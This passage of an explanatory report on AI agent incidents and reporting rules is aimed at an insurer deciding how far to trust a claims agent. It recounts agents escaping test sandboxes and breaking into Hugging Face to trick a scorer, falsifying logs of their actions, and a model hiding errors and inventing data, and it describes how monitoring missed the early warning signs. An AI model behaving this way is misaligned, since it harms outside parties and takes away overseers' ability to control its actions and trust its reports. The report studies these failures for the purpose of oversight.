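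If a 60-day stage had begun on the day of the Medicare breach, it would have ended on 18 August. By then, OpenAI would have had an entry in its own files for about a week, but Services Australia would have seen no incident on record and could have approved the next stage in good faith. The same would have happened to anyone relying on public disclosure in the other three cases.

A shorter delay also weakens the record. In a 60-day stage at 50 claims a day, the claims agent decides 3,000 claims. If each harmful failure takes 54 days to reach the firm's log, then on the last day the log can contain failures only from the first six days, which is 300 claims. A log with no harmful failures would therefore support a failure rate below 1 in 100 instead of below 1 in 1,000. If failures take 83 days to reach the log, it contains no evidence about the stage by then.

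Insurance failures may surface sooner than these did, because a traveller whose claim the agent refuses at least knows about the refusal. The Medicare agent was running inside OpenAI, with no customer to complain, and the company found the incident only in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But these delays come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, so they leave out those still hidden.

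### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best documented agent incident came to light much faster, partly because the victim noticed it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, five days after the first breach, Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part.

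OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical account, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and investigators traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July, the company discovered that agents had taken control of part of its research infrastructure. It blocked the route they had used and resumed testing two days later. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route.

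The leaders handling the 5 July incident hadn't understood what the agents' earlier communication meant. OpenAI had much of the information it needed to delay the restart, but nobody had put it together. A count of outsiders known to have been harmed would still have been zero. A record of near misses would have been more useful for a decision like that one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI didn't pay them. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised.

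The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Investigators of a human conspiracy rarely learn this much about what the participants were thinking.

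Even so, the record had serious gaps. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Most transcripts were missing some activity. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found examples that were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the main research model, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved under different conditions.

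OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). They didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. Someone deciding whether to let a related model do more would need those answers.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the incident. The next incident may look different and could therefore be harder to catch.

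### What records miss in learned systems

OpenAI's investigators found circumstances that made the behaviour more likely, but no faulty component that explained it. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which OpenAI says "may have contributed".

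These are good clues, and they suggest removing impossible tasks and correcting the rewards. But the insurance firm can't inspect its own agent for the same fault, so it can only test whether the agent behaves similarly.

Some failures never enter a record because they look like successes. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in development, wrote itself notes to hide errors from users, and that some of these notes told it to invent missing data. Another model answered a question correctly, then put its own file online to satisfy a request for a web source. A user would have seen a correct answer with a citation. A wrong but plausible refusal from the claims agent could go unnoticed in the same way.

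Near misses are even easier to overlook because there may be no victim. Australia's government systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, and the prime minister said investigators would look into why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which researchers got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. If criminals had done the same, the user would not have known to report it. The firm can log every payment its software blocks, but it will probably never hear about a fraudster who gave up when one more document would have fooled the agent.

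A record can also list a problem as fixed without showing what else the fix changed. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed one route but left the agents just as persistent in looking for another, and some of Waymo's recalls didn't stop the behaviour they were meant to correct. If a developer retrains an agent to give up on impossible tasks, the agent may also start giving up on difficult ones. For the insurer, this could send hundreds of simple claims to adjusters unnecessarily, and an incident log wouldn't normally include them.

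### Failures nobody had thought to test

Despite these gaps, one reliable report is enough to show that a failure is possible, even if nobody knows how often it happens. The test OpenAI was running in July measured how well agents could hack software. It wasn't designed to find out whether hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would organise themselves to cheat. OpenAI has since said it will expand its tests to cover unauthorised actions and interactions between agents.

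Incidents outside a company can also reveal unexpected behaviour. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. Someone testing whether agents would communicate without permission might have watched their shared files and not thought to check an abandoned website.

The firm can turn reports like these into its own tests. After reading about the Medicare breach, it could give the claims agent a simulated claim that depends on a hospital record the agent has no permission to open. If the agent tries to open the record instead of asking an adjuster, the firm has found a problem in its own deployment without needing to know how often such incidents happen elsewhere.

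The absence of reports is much weaker evidence. If no database mentions an agent that mishandled travel claims, agents may handle these claims well, or few insurers may use agents for them, or insurers that had problems may not have reported them. A vendor that points to the lack of reports hasn't given the head of claims a good reason to extend the agent's authority.

### Reporting duties in force

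Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the accompanying code of practice, which sets specific deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Fortune (2026) also reports a two-day limit for the most severe incidents.

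These periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice it. If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. But the report would have gone to European authorities, and the code wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia or the public.

The rules also leave gaps. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the Article 55 duties begin once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement may have brought part of the incident within the rules. The wiki posts didn't clearly fit any category in the code, although the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about them. It wouldn't say when the report had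 arrived.

The AI Act has separate incident-reporting rules for high-risk uses of AI. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but doesn't mention deciding travel claims, so the firm may not have to report its agent's mistakes even after those dates.

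US federal law has no general requirement to report AI incidents. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services since 1 January 2026. They must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably falls outside the definition.

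New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A company that takes two months to discover an incident can still meet this deadline.

Neither state's law would require an insurer to report that its agent had wrongly refused to pay hospital bills, or guarantee that the insurer learns about failures of the model it uses. The insurer should therefore require the vendor to report such failures in their contract. The vendor could agree to report any incident involving the same model or a closely related one, including incidents in its own tests, within five days of discovering it.

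### Reports designed for agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for disclosing misalignment, or model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The disclosed cases may not amount to security breaches, and OpenAI may publish one before it has finished fixing the problem. It released six initial reports. Staff can flag possible incidents, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide which to investigate. A government official's email quoted by Information Age gives targets of six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation.

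Faster reporting would be a clear improvement. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* shows that OpenAI discovered at least two of the first six cases on 25 May, 114 days before publication. But OpenAI still decides what to disclose. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. OpenAI warns that the six reports aren't a full list and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

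METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask what drove the agent to misbehave and how training or deployment produced that drive. This would cover much of what the Hugging Face investigation had to leave out, but companies would have to give outsiders far more access.

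*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes what incident reports should contain and what companies should keep for investigators. The most useful material includes logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools. An insurer's logs would contain travellers' medical letters, so the insurer could restrict access to them and publish a description of the failure without the patient's details.

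*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists unresolved questions about reporting: which incidents companies should have to report, how the information required should change as an investigation proceeds, and how far reports should use fixed categories instead of free description. Fixed categories make incidents easier to count, but a form designed before July 2026 is unlikely to have had a category for 700 agents organising their own attack.

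The firm could issue a short notice within a day of finding a problem, giving the agent's version, its tools and what went wrong, and add the cause later. The head of claims could then postpone an agent's promotion while someone investigates, even if that takes months.
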